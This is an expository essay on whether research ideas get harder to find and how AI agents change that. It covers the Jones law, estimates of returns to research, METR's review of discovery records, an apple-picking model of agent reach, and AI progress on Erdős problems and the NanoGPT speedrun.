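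Cunningham lists plant breeding among the fields where AI will add little, because selecting the best plants from the last crop is a trivial statistical problem. In Barbados, however, choosing the parents coincided with a five- to sevenfold drop in the number of seedlings per success, which suggests that breeding has more structure than this. Part of the difference arose because the older programme had already found its easiest varieties.

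Cunningham expects AI to help most on problems with regular landscapes, such as predicting how proteins fold. In a later essay, *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), he considers the common claim that a shortage of experiments will hold AI research back. If the results depend on very many independent factors, nothing can replace collecting data. If a few underlying factors explain most of the results, thinking harder helps, and he believes that many fields that seemed complicated have turned out to be of this second kind.

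He does not count such fields, and protein folding supports only part of his case. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without a new experiment, but only because it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured.

Structure does not remove diminishing returns, and good predictions can even make them steeper. Suppose a program has five possible changes, each of which would save one hour if it worked, and their chances of working are 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 1%. Testing all five saves 0.96 hours on average, in any order. A searcher that cannot tell the changes apart expects to save about 0.19 hours with each test. One that can tell them apart tests the most promising first, so its expected savings fall from 0.8 hours over the first two tests to 0.16 hours over the other three.

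Cunningham's draft also suggests that past productivity growth is the best guide to future growth, because it shows how much a field gains from accumulated knowledge. Error-correcting codes are a clear exception, because their designers have made so much progress that codes for long messages have almost no room left to improve.

### The Jones law

Nobody can map the landscape of a whole field. Economists instead relate the field's overall rate of progress to the effort that goes into it, usually with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

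(1/*A*)(d*A*/d*t*) = θ *A*^(−β) *I*^λ

The left side is the growth rate of *A*, which here stands for algorithmic efficiency. *I* is the research input at a given moment, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate that the same research input produces. If β is 0, past progress does not affect that rate. Thorstad's pond, where the easy fish are caught first, corresponds to a positive β.

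The exponent λ measures how well research works in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many make progress only 1.41 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". It happens because some researchers duplicate each other's work, and others start a project before they can learn from a colleague's result.

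Crowding can be severe even when nobody repeats a test. Suppose an engineer wants the largest setting a program can handle without running out of memory, and there are 1,024 possible answers. Ten tests in sequence find it, because each halves the remaining range. Ten engineers who each run one test at the same time can only divide the range into 11 parts, which leaves about 93 possible answers. On a random landscape, running the tests at the same time would lose nothing, because no result helps to choose the next trial.

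The *returns to research*, *r*, combine the two exponents:

*r* = λ/β

When research input grows exponentially, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. It also equals the growth rate of efficiency (*A*) divided by the growth rate of research input (*I*). If research input grows by 20% a year and efficiency settles at a growth rate of 10%, *r* is 0.5. Estimates of *r* differ widely between fields. Whether *r* exceeds 1 becomes critical when AI systems supply the research input themselves.

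Suppose β = 1, λ = 0.5, and 100 researchers double a program's efficiency in the first year. Because β is 1, a constant team adds the same absolute amount to *A* every year, so the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. A team of 400 would take half as long for each doubling. To double efficiency every year, the laboratory would have to quadruple its staff every year. Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires two doublings of research input, so *r* is 0.5.

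Another field could have β = 2 and λ = 1, which also gives *r* = 0.5. It would need the same fourfold annual growth in staff to sustain a yearly doubling. But with a team of constant size, if the first doubling took one year, the second would take four and the third sixteen. So *r* alone does not determine how quickly progress slows when research input stops growing.

Random draws from a Pareto distribution produce the Jones law exactly, with β equal to the tail exponent and λ equal to 1. For the heavy-tailed search in the table of trials, *r* is one third. The exponential and bounded cases do not fit the law, because their *r* keeps falling as the search continues. Using a constant *r* therefore means assuming that there is no ceiling, and that efficiency can rise forever if research input does. The law may describe decades of progress well without showing that a ceiling is near.

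### What a single number hides

The Jones law describes the state of a field with one number, *A*, which is hard to define for software. Erdil and colleagues note that a new method may save more computing power in large applications than in small ones, and may help with one task but not another. So a program can be twice as efficient at one size and ten times as efficient at another.

Even a perfect measurement of *A* would not show which ideas remain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) argues that a searcher's current best result is generally not enough to predict its further progress. The exception is a random landscape like Kortum's, where the chance of improvement depends only on the current best.

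Suppose two laboratories start with the same training program and each double its efficiency. One adjusts hundreds of settings, while the other invents a new way to update the network and leaves the settings alone. Both programs now have the same *A*, so the Jones law predicts the same future progress for both. But an AI agent that is good at adjusting settings and poor at inventing methods would find plenty to improve in the second laboratory's program and very little in the first's.

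## What decades of research effort show

Economists test whether ideas get harder to find by comparing a field's rate of progress with the number of people working in it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues made this comparison for computer chips, crops, medicine and the whole American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020).

The economists define *research productivity* as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers. If 100 researchers improve a technology by 10% a year, and ten years later it takes 200 to match that rate, research productivity has halved. Companies seldom report how many people work on one technology, so the economists divided research spending by the pay of a worker with a university degree. They call the result the *effective number of researchers*. It does not rise merely because salaries do,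 and it gives less weight to less talented researchers if companies pay them less.

### Chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times the effective number of researchers it took in 1971, so research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

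How far research productivity fell depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 8 when they weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. The factor was 26 when they counted all spending by specialist chip companies and gave conglomerates less weight. Counting only Intel's spending would give 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) also calculated that if researchers' pay had risen faster than they first assumed, the annual fall in productivity would be 5.8% instead of 6.8%.

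American crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. The table covers 1969 to 2009, and its last column counts research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides, as well as research on better seeds.

| Crop | Rise in seed research | Fall in productivity, seed research only | Fall in productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold | 12-fold |
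| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 4-fold | none (it rose) |
| Wheat | 6-fold | 12-fold | 4-fold |

In medicine, the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, while research effort has risen ninefold. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but it then partly recovered, and by 2014 the overall fall was fivefold. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over 1 year in 2006. The productivity of cancer research had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so a field's research productivity can rise before it falls.

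Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen across the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while the growth rate had fallen by almost half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate it halves every 13 years. Declines within individual fields would not have been enough to show this, because productivity could fall in every field and still hold steady across the economy if researchers kept moving to new problems.

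### How progress stayed steady

The growth rate equals research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. In the chip industry, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 while the number of researchers rose by the same factor, so chip density kept doubling every two years. Data on chip density alone would therefore have shown no sign of diminishing returns.

From 1971 to 2014, density doubled about 21 times, a gain of roughly 3 million-fold. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have doubled only about 10 times, a gain of roughly a thousandfold. This rough figure comes from the Jones law, using the strength of diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues estimated.

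In the Jones law, β measures how strongly returns diminish. With steady growth, β equals the annual fall in research productivity divided by the annual growth of the technology. For chips, β is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. (A doubling every two years is 35% a year with continuous compounding.) β is 3.4 for the economy as a whole and 7.2 for corn seeds. Each doubling of chip density reduced research productivity by about 13%, whereas a doubling of the whole economy's productivity would reduce it by about 90%.

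Diminishing returns were weaker for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though research productivity fell faster for chips. Chip researchers made far more progress each year, so they used up the easy ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept hiring researchers because better chips are useful in many industries.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the work, points out that 25 doublings had made chips about 32 million times as dense. It argues that nobody should be surprised that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. Measured by density added per researcher, productivity had risen more than a million-fold.

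Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, write that they would object much less to the study by Bloom and colleagues if its title had asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. Bloom and colleagues concede that this title would be more accurate in some ways. The objection has less force for AI research, where proportional gains matter more than absolute ones.

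### Estimates of the returns to research

The quickest way to estimate the returns to research, *r*, is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For chips this gives 35/6.8, or about 5, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. For the American economy from 1948 to 2014, Erdil and colleagues divide 1.41% by 5.15% and get 0.27.

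Dividing the growth rates can give a badly wrong *r*. A team that never grows but makes some progress would have an infinite *r*, because its research input grows by 0%. The method works when progress has settled at a pace that matches the growth of the input. If a field is still slowing down after a fast start, progress that a team of constant size would also have made is wrongly attributed to growth in the input.

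Stockfish, an open-source chess program, shows how large the error can be. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as the research input. They measured output in Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Doubling Stockfish's computing power raises its rating by about 99 Elo points, so they could convert its rating into efficiency.

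Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the quick method gives an *r* of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the Jones law to all 255 data points, allowing for random variation and for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The fitted *r* was 0.83. At that value, 23% annual growth in testing could sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency in the long run, so most of the 55% was temporary.

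| Field | *r* from dividing growth rates | Fitted *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

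The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients. SAT solvers check whether a long list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. The reinforcement-learning row measures how much practice an AI needs to learn a video game, not how much computing power it uses.

Most of these software estimates are far above the figure for the economy, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes the critical value of 1. The chess estimate is a little more than one standard error below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess more weight than the other software fields because the chess data are the best.

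### Problems with the data

The last four estimates each rest on a single observation, the average pace of progress over a period of four to twenty-one years. Erdil and colleagues combined this observation with a very broad starting assumption, that *r* had a 90% chance of lying between 0.027 and 37.5. One observation narrowed that range a great deal, but it cannot show whether the Jones law fits the field at all, or whether progress sped up or slowed down within the period.

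The only range that excludes 1, the one for SAT solvers, depends on an assumed growth rate that may be rough. Erdil and colleagues started from another group's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Hardware efficiency had doubled about every two years, so they assumed that algorithmic efficiency had too.

Headcount is also a poor measure of research input. For these four fields, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had published papers on each one. Such a count misses ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, an idea that came largely from image recognition research. A narrow count usually grows faster than a broad one because a new field starts with few people. If the true input grew more slowly than the count, the estimate of *r* is too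 low.

Headcounts also ignore how much computing power each researcher has. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and if it made some of the progress possible, the estimates overstate what additional researchers could achieve alone. This error and the error from narrow counts bias *r* in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

There are 67 yearly readings for the American economy, but research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that their effects are hard to separate. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the readings are worth only about three independent ones for estimating β and λ separately. They could not even rule out that measured research effort had no influence on productivity. If it had none, a rise in research effort alongside steady growth would not show that ideas had become harder to find.

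That doubt is serious for the economy as a whole, where many things besides research affect growth. It is less convincing for chips, because density is very unlikely to have kept doubling if the industry had stopped doing research. The chip data support diminishing returns under every count of researchers that Bloom and colleagues tried. The exact value of *r* in AI research is much less certain.

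### Whether AI has raised the pace

All these records end before AI systems did much research themselves. If AI has since added much to research input, discoveries should now be arriving faster. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for such a speed-up in public records of discoveries, taking January 2026 as the likely turning point.

None of the seven optimisation records examined shows a clear acceleration. The most detailed record is for the chess engine Stockfish. A third party plays 20,000 games between each development version and an old version on the same machine, so the results reflect software alone. Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, or about 50 a year. Because equal Elo gains correspond to equal percentage gains in efficiency, this is steady exponential progress. METR found only one change credited to a language model, which made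 the program 0.6% faster.

Gurobi is a commercial program for planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Its maker runs each new version on the same machine and the same set of problems. The four annual releases from 2022 to 2025 were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster than their predecessors. Together they made the program about 1.4 times as fast. METR quotes Grace (2013), who wrote that some algorithms of this kind had roughly doubled in speed each year. At that rate, four years would have made the program 16 times as fast. In a public library of similar planning problems, the largest waves of better solutions came in late 2019 and early 2020.

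The fourth record was the exponent for multiplying large matrices, which fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. The six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024. No one had set a new record in a prize competition for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia text since October 2023. AI systems had contributed to the other two records, the NanoGPT speedrun and a race to train an image classifier. An AI system from Hiverge cut the image classifier record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, an improvement that METR does not consider outstanding by historical standards.

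Discoveries of software security flaws rose sharply over the same period. The last column of the table scales the 2026 figures to a full year and compares them with 2025.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to | Marked as found with AI in 2026 | Annual pace relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 | 11 times |
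| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 | 2.5 times |

Many of the new finds are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws marked as AI finds, 12 had the lowest severity rating. But reports of serious flaws have also increased. Epoch AI (2026) counts around 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws published by notable organisations in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record from before April. That month, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws on its own.

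METR offers four possible reasons for the contrast: people may spend more on AI to find flaws than to optimise software, AI may be better suited to finding flaws, companies may keep their optimisations secret, and some of the records may be too poor to show a change.

A record changes only when a new design beats all earlier ones, so much more searching may still leave it unchanged. Suppose people try designs at random at a constant pace for ten years, and in the eleventh year AI makes the pace ten times as fast. That year has as many trials as the previous ten combined, so there is a 50% chance that the best design came from the earlier period and the record stays where it was. In a program with many undiscovered flaws, by contrast, ten times as much searching would find about ten times as many flaws.

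Slow progress in the past can be a poor guide to how much improvement remains. Two months after METR's note, OpenAI's algorithm lowered the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371 to 2.25, about 50 times the total reduction from 2010 to 2024. Gurobi publishes a new version only once a year, so METR's data could not yet include any gains from 2026.

AI companies may plausibly be keeping improvements secret. OpenAI has announced that work by its model GPT-5.6 Sol made text generation more than 15% more efficient, but it has not put the improvement into any public record. Anthropic has limited how much its Fable 5 model will help customers develop their own language models. But secrecy cannot explain the records for chess or text compression, because Stockfish's code is public and the compression contest pays people for beating the record.

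Differences in spending could explain more. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing security flaws. Spending may also have increased the number of flaws that people find without AI, since only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 show any sign of AI involvement. METR has no figures for spending on using AI to improve Stockfish or Gurobi, so slow progress could mean that AI is bad at these problems, that little room for improvement remains, or that few people have tried.

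## What a stronger model finds after a weaker one has stopped

An AI agent that stops finding improvements may have found all of them, or only those it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty separate these cases with a simple model in which the possible improvements to a design are apples on a tree. A human can pick any apple, but slowly. A robot picks far more apples for the same money but cannot reach the high branches. If each picks four apples from identical trees, both trees have the same number left, but the robot has taken only low ones. A second robot of the same height will therefore find fewer apples within reach on the first robot's tree than on the human's.

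An improvement counts as low if an agent can find it and high if only a human can, however easy or hard it seems to people.

### The apple-picking model

Two numbers describe an agent. Its *reach*, *q*, is the share of all possible improvements that it is able to find at all. Its *search rate*, s_A, is how fast it finds the improvements within its reach, per unit of spending. The human search rate is s_H. If x_H is the money spent on humans and x_A the money spent on agents, then

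improvements remaining = *q*·e^(−s_H x_H − s_A x_A) + (1−*q*)·e^(−s_H x_H)

The first term covers the improvements that both the agent and humans can find. The second covers those that only humans can find, so spending on agents does not affect it. Both terms shrink exponentially because a given amount of spending always reduces what is left to find by the same proportion.

Suppose spending is in millions of dollars, humans have a search rate of 1, and an agent has a search rate of 10 and a reach of 0.6.

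| Spending | Found by the agent alone | Found by humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 38% | 10% |
| $200,000 | 52% | 18% |
| $500,000 | 60% | 39% |
| $1 million | 60% | 63% |
| $2 million | 60% | 86% |

The agent starts much faster but never gets past 60%. Humans overtake it at a budget of about $916,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon on this problem.

### When to go back to humans

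The cheapest plan uses the agent first and then switches to humans. An extra dollar spent on the agent finds improvements in proportion to s_A and to the number left within its reach. An extra dollar spent on humans finds them in proportion to s_H and to the number left anywhere. The time to switch is when the two are equal:

s_A·*q*·e^(−s_A x_A) = s_H·[*q*·e^(−s_A x_A) + (1−*q*)]

Past human work multiplies both sides by the same factor, e^(−s_H x_H), so it cancels out. Moving the terms with e^(−s_A x_A) to one side gives *q*(s_A−s_H)·e^(−s_A x_A) = (1−*q*)s_H, and taking logarithms gives

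x_A = (1/s_A) ln[*q*(s_A−s_H)/((1−*q*)s_H)]

In the example, the expression in square brackets is 0.6 × 9 / 0.4 = 13.5, and its natural logarithm is 2.60, so spending should return to humans after $260,000. By then the agent has found 55.6% of all improvements. Humans can search for all of the remaining 44.4%, while the agent can reach only a tenth of them (4.4% of the total). Because the agent searches at ten times the human rate, the two are equally productive at this point.

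If *q* times s_A is less than s_H, the formula gives a negative number and the agent is not worth using. An agent that searches ten times as fast as humans is therefore worth using only if its reach, *q*, is more than 10%.

The formula also explains why running the same agent twice does not double the gain. With a second $260,000, the agent would find only another 4.1% of all improvements, whereas humans would find 10.2% with that money. Humans would have needed $811,000 to match the agent's first run, but only $908,000 to match both runs. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that two agents can be worse than two humans even when one agent is as good as one human.

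Past human work cancels out, so the agent finds the same 55.6% of whatever improvements humans have left. If humans had already spent $1 million, 36.8% of all the improvements would remain. The agent would find 20.4% of the total and leave 16.4%. It adds less when it starts from a better design, but its final design is better.

When humans resume work, each million dollars removes 63% of what remains, as it did before the agent ran. Each release of a stronger agent therefore causes a one-time jump in progress, whereas in the standard models of AI research, better AI speeds up progress permanently. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look fairly smooth, because companies release new models often, AI also helps human researchers, and human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

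### Three generations

Suppose a company releases a second agent with a reach of 0.8 and a third with a reach of 0.9. Both still have a search rate of 10, and no humans work on the problem between releases. Each agent starts from its predecessor's design and stops when spending should return to humans.

| Generation | Reach | Share of all improvements found | Share still remaining | Part of the remainder it removed | Cost |
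|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 56% | $260,000 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 50% | $240,000 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 50% | $240,000 |

The second agent, for instance, starts with the 0.044 that the first agent could have found but didn't, plus 0.2 that no agent could find before. It stops when 0.022 of this 0.244 is left, so it finds 0.222.

The gains shrink quickly as a share of all improvements, but the second and third agents each remove half of what the previous one left, for the same price. Having humans do either job would have cost $693,000.

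Whether the later gains are worth less depends on how the improvements combine. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, each improvement saves the same amount of time, and all of them together would bring the running time close to zero. The three agents successively cut it to 44, 22 and 11 seconds, so each makes the program at least twice as fast. If there are instead 100 possible improvements and each speeds the program up by 5%, the first agent makes it about 15 times as fast, the second 3 times and the third 1.7 times.

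Cunningham and Shetty also connect their model to the Jones law by making efficiency depend on the human effort that would have been needed to reach the same point. That effort is $0.81 million after the first agent, $1.50 million after the second and $2.20 million after the third. If β is 0.5, efficiency is proportional to the square of that effort, so it rises to 0.66, 2.26 and 4.83 in arbitrary units. Each agent then adds more efficiency than the last, although the second multiplies it by 3.4 and the third by only 2.1.

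### Why a later generation may find less or more

The gains halve in this example only because of the reaches chosen for it. After the first generation, each agent's gain is proportional to how much its reach exceeds its predecessor's.

| Improvements in the newly reached range | Reach of the three agents | First finds | Second finds | Third finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
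| Few | 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 | 0.556 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Many | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.444 |

In the last row, the gains grow even though each agent starts from a design that earlier agents have already improved. Earlier searching therefore does not by itself make a later generation find less. Each generation's gains depend on how many improvements are within its reach but were too hard for the previous one. A much more capable agent may still find little if a problem has many easy improvements, many very hard ones and few in between.

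These shares cannot grow forever. In the last row, only 0.111 of all improvements remain after the third agent, so a fourth must find less.

Cunningham and Shetty suggest that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, offers agents relatively few easy improvements, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Changes to prompts, or to the software that runs a finished model, are cheap to test, so agents may find many improvements there. Cunningham and Shetty base this on judgement, not on counts of improvements. If they are right, early agents will leave much more for their successors to find in pre-training than in prompting.

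### Speed and reach

A new model can search faster, reach further, or both. Suppose the second agent has the same reach as the first, 0.6, but searches ten times as fast. The first agent left 4.4% of improvements within reach, and the second finds 4.0% before it stops. Another tenfold increase in speed could add at most 0.4%. In the original example, raising the reach to 0.8 at the same speed added 22.2%.

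Higher speed alone lets an agent find the improvements within its reach sooner, but doesn't bring more of them within reach. Cheaper computing has the same effect, as does running more copies of an agent on the same task. Speed helps more on a fresh problem, where the faster agent would find 59.6% of all improvements for $50,000, while the slower one finds 55.6% for $260,000. This comparison assumes that search consists only of thinking, but in AI research agents also have to wait for experiments, which use scarce computing power.

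Speed and reach can be hard to tell apart in practice. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness (software that directs a model's work) that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888. Extra computing and a better way of organising the work produced solutions that a single query to the same model had not. Reach therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and a company can extend it without training a new model.

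### Tao and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Terence Tao described the same pattern of jumps and stops in *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They were discussing problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had collected about 1,100 of them on a website. AI had helped to solve about fifty of these, and roughly 600 were still open.

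Tao said that AI models had solved some of these problems entirely by themselves for about a month, and then the solutions stopped. He knew of three attempts to run leading models on every open problem at once. They produced minor observations and found some already published solutions, but nothing new.

Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres, let loose in a mountain range full of cliffs. They soon clear all the low cliffs, and the high ones remain. He expected people to try again after the next big advance in the models, when "a few more will be breached". Patel drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same facts. Once a model reaches a certain level, it can attempt every problem at that level, which no human expert has time to do.

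The three failed rounds suggest that the models had reached a limit that extra effort would not overcome. Tao estimated that AI tools succeed on about 1 to 2% of problems in systematic studies. At a 1% chance of success per attempt, three rounds on the 600 open problems would have solved about 18. They solved none, which suggests that the earlier successes came from an easier group of problems. This fits Tao's description of the fifty problems solved earlier. Almost all of them had practically no literature, so few people had seriously tried to solve them.

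Stronger systems soon went further. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model on 700 open problems in January and solved four. In May, another DeepMind team's agent solved nine out of 353. The same month, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented full or partial solutions to ten more long-standing problems.

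Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) then set a much harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They tried five AI systems on 68 of the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open in August, with $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. But by 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks solutions from any source. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's mass release of proofs that month.

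For that release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems from across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases.

| AI system | Problems tried | Solved in full | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Gemini, January | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind's agent, May | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
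| GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's model, October | about 4,000 across mathematics | about 234 | 6% |

Each row uses a different set of problems, so the table cannot show exactly how much more the stronger models could solve. The 68 problems were also much harder than a typical problem on Bloom's list, and only complete proofs in Lean counted. Still, Tao was right that solutions would resume with better models, though "a few more" was far too low an estimate.

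Higher spending probably does not explain the jump in October. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000 on average, and DeepMind's agent had already cost a few hundred dollars per problem in May. The biggest results may be exceptions. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for a proof about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, and probably used far more computing for it.

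The jumps look sharper on lists of open problems than on design problems because a model that gets most of the way to a proof scores nothing. Tao told Patel that AI tools had been very poor at producing partial progress for others to build on, so the next model may have to start again. On a design problem, a program that runs 2% faster counts as progress, and the next agent can start from it.

A list of open problems also has no ceiling. Tao (2026) points out in *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing, and that there is no limit to how difficult problems can be. Nobody can therefore say what share of all mathematics is within a model's reach, whereas the share of possible improvement within its reach has a clear meaning on a design problem with a known ceiling.

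### Where the assumptions fail

The apple-picking model assumes that finding one improvement does not change the chance of finding another. Bloom chose his 68 problems to come close to meeting this assumption, avoiding any whose solution would immediately solve another. Research problems are often more connected than that. Quanta Magazine reports that after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, about sums and products of numbers.

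One paper in the October release proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. When discoveries build on each other like this, a generation that finds many improvements can leave more for its successor to find than the apple-picking model predicts.

One improvement can also make another redundant. Suppose two changes to a program each save five seconds by avoiding the same slow memory transfer. Once an agent has made the first change, the second saves nothing. Under the apple-picking model, the second would still count as an improvement to be found, so the model would overstate what is left for a stronger agent.

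The model's assumption that a stronger agent can find everything a weaker one can, and more, may also be wrong. In a post on 8 September, Tao (2026) wrote that no clear frontier separates the problems AI can solve from those it can't. He blamed this partly on how fast the technology changes and partly on AI companies not disclosing their failures.

In a small example from the First Proof results, the best system solved nine of the ten problems, and another system solved the one it missed. That could be chance. The test also deducted points for wrong answers, so systems had a reason to leave a problem blank when unsure.

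If different agents have different blind spots, a new agent can add a lot without being any stronger. Suppose two agents each have a reach of 0.6, and whether one can find an improvement has no bearing on whether the other can. The second agent can find 60% of the 40% that the first misses, which adds 24% of all improvements and brings the total to 84%. The stronger second-generation agent in the original example added 20%. A laboratory whose best agent has stopped finding improvements may therefore gain more from trying a competitor's agent than from running its own again.

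The switch back to humans depends on the remaining assumption, which is that humans can find every improvement and find easy and hard ones at the same rate. As *q* approaches 1, the share of improvements that only humans can find approaches zero, and x_A in the formula grows without limit. If agents search faster than humans and can find everything that humans can, spending never switches back to humans.

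Mathematics may be approaching that point. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with help from internal Claude models. The long failure to prove it shows that mathematicians solve hard problems more slowly than easy ones, though they might eventually have proved it alone.

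The best plan changes considerably if humans are slower to find the improvements that an agent cannot. The first agent, with its reach of 0.6, cannot find 40% of the improvements. If humans find those at only a tenth of their usual rate, and no human work has been done yet, the agent should run until it has cost $491,000 instead of $260,000. Finding half of that 40% by human effort alone would cost about $6.9 million, so a laboratory might do better to wait for the next generation of agents.

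## The NanoGPT speed record as a test case

The apple-picking model needs figures for how fast people and AI agents improve the same design, and the NanoGPT speedrun provides some. The contest publishes the code for every record, so a researcher can start an agent from any past record and compare its progress with people's progress from the same point.

Entrants train a language model on eight H100 chips and try to reach a target *loss* on a sample of web text in the least time. The model predicts each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the sample, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions. The target is 3.28, roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-2. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27.

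The loss varies a little from run to run, so entrants must repeat their runs until they can show, at the 1% significance level, that the average is low enough. Apart from a few rules like this, "anything and everything is fair game", according to *modded-nanogpt*, the page of the project Keller Jordan started. Entrants may redesign the network, change how it learns or rewrite the low-level code, and nobody knows how much faster training can get.

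The record table in *modded-nanogpt* begins on 28 May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 86 seconds, about 31 times as fast.

### Where the speed-up came from

In April 2026 METR sorted the 77 records by the origin of their main idea.

| Origin | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | Flash Attention 3, a library of fast code for part of the network | 6.7 times |
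| Adapted from existing work | Extra connections between layers, in a pattern borrowed from another type of network | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the contest | Muon, a new optimiser | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to the total speed-up of 31 times, apart from rounding. Most of the speed-up therefore came from applying what researchers elsewhere already knew. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, which run to January 2025. It is an *optimiser*, the rule that adjusts a network after each batch of text, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. A third of the records after January 2025 were inventions.

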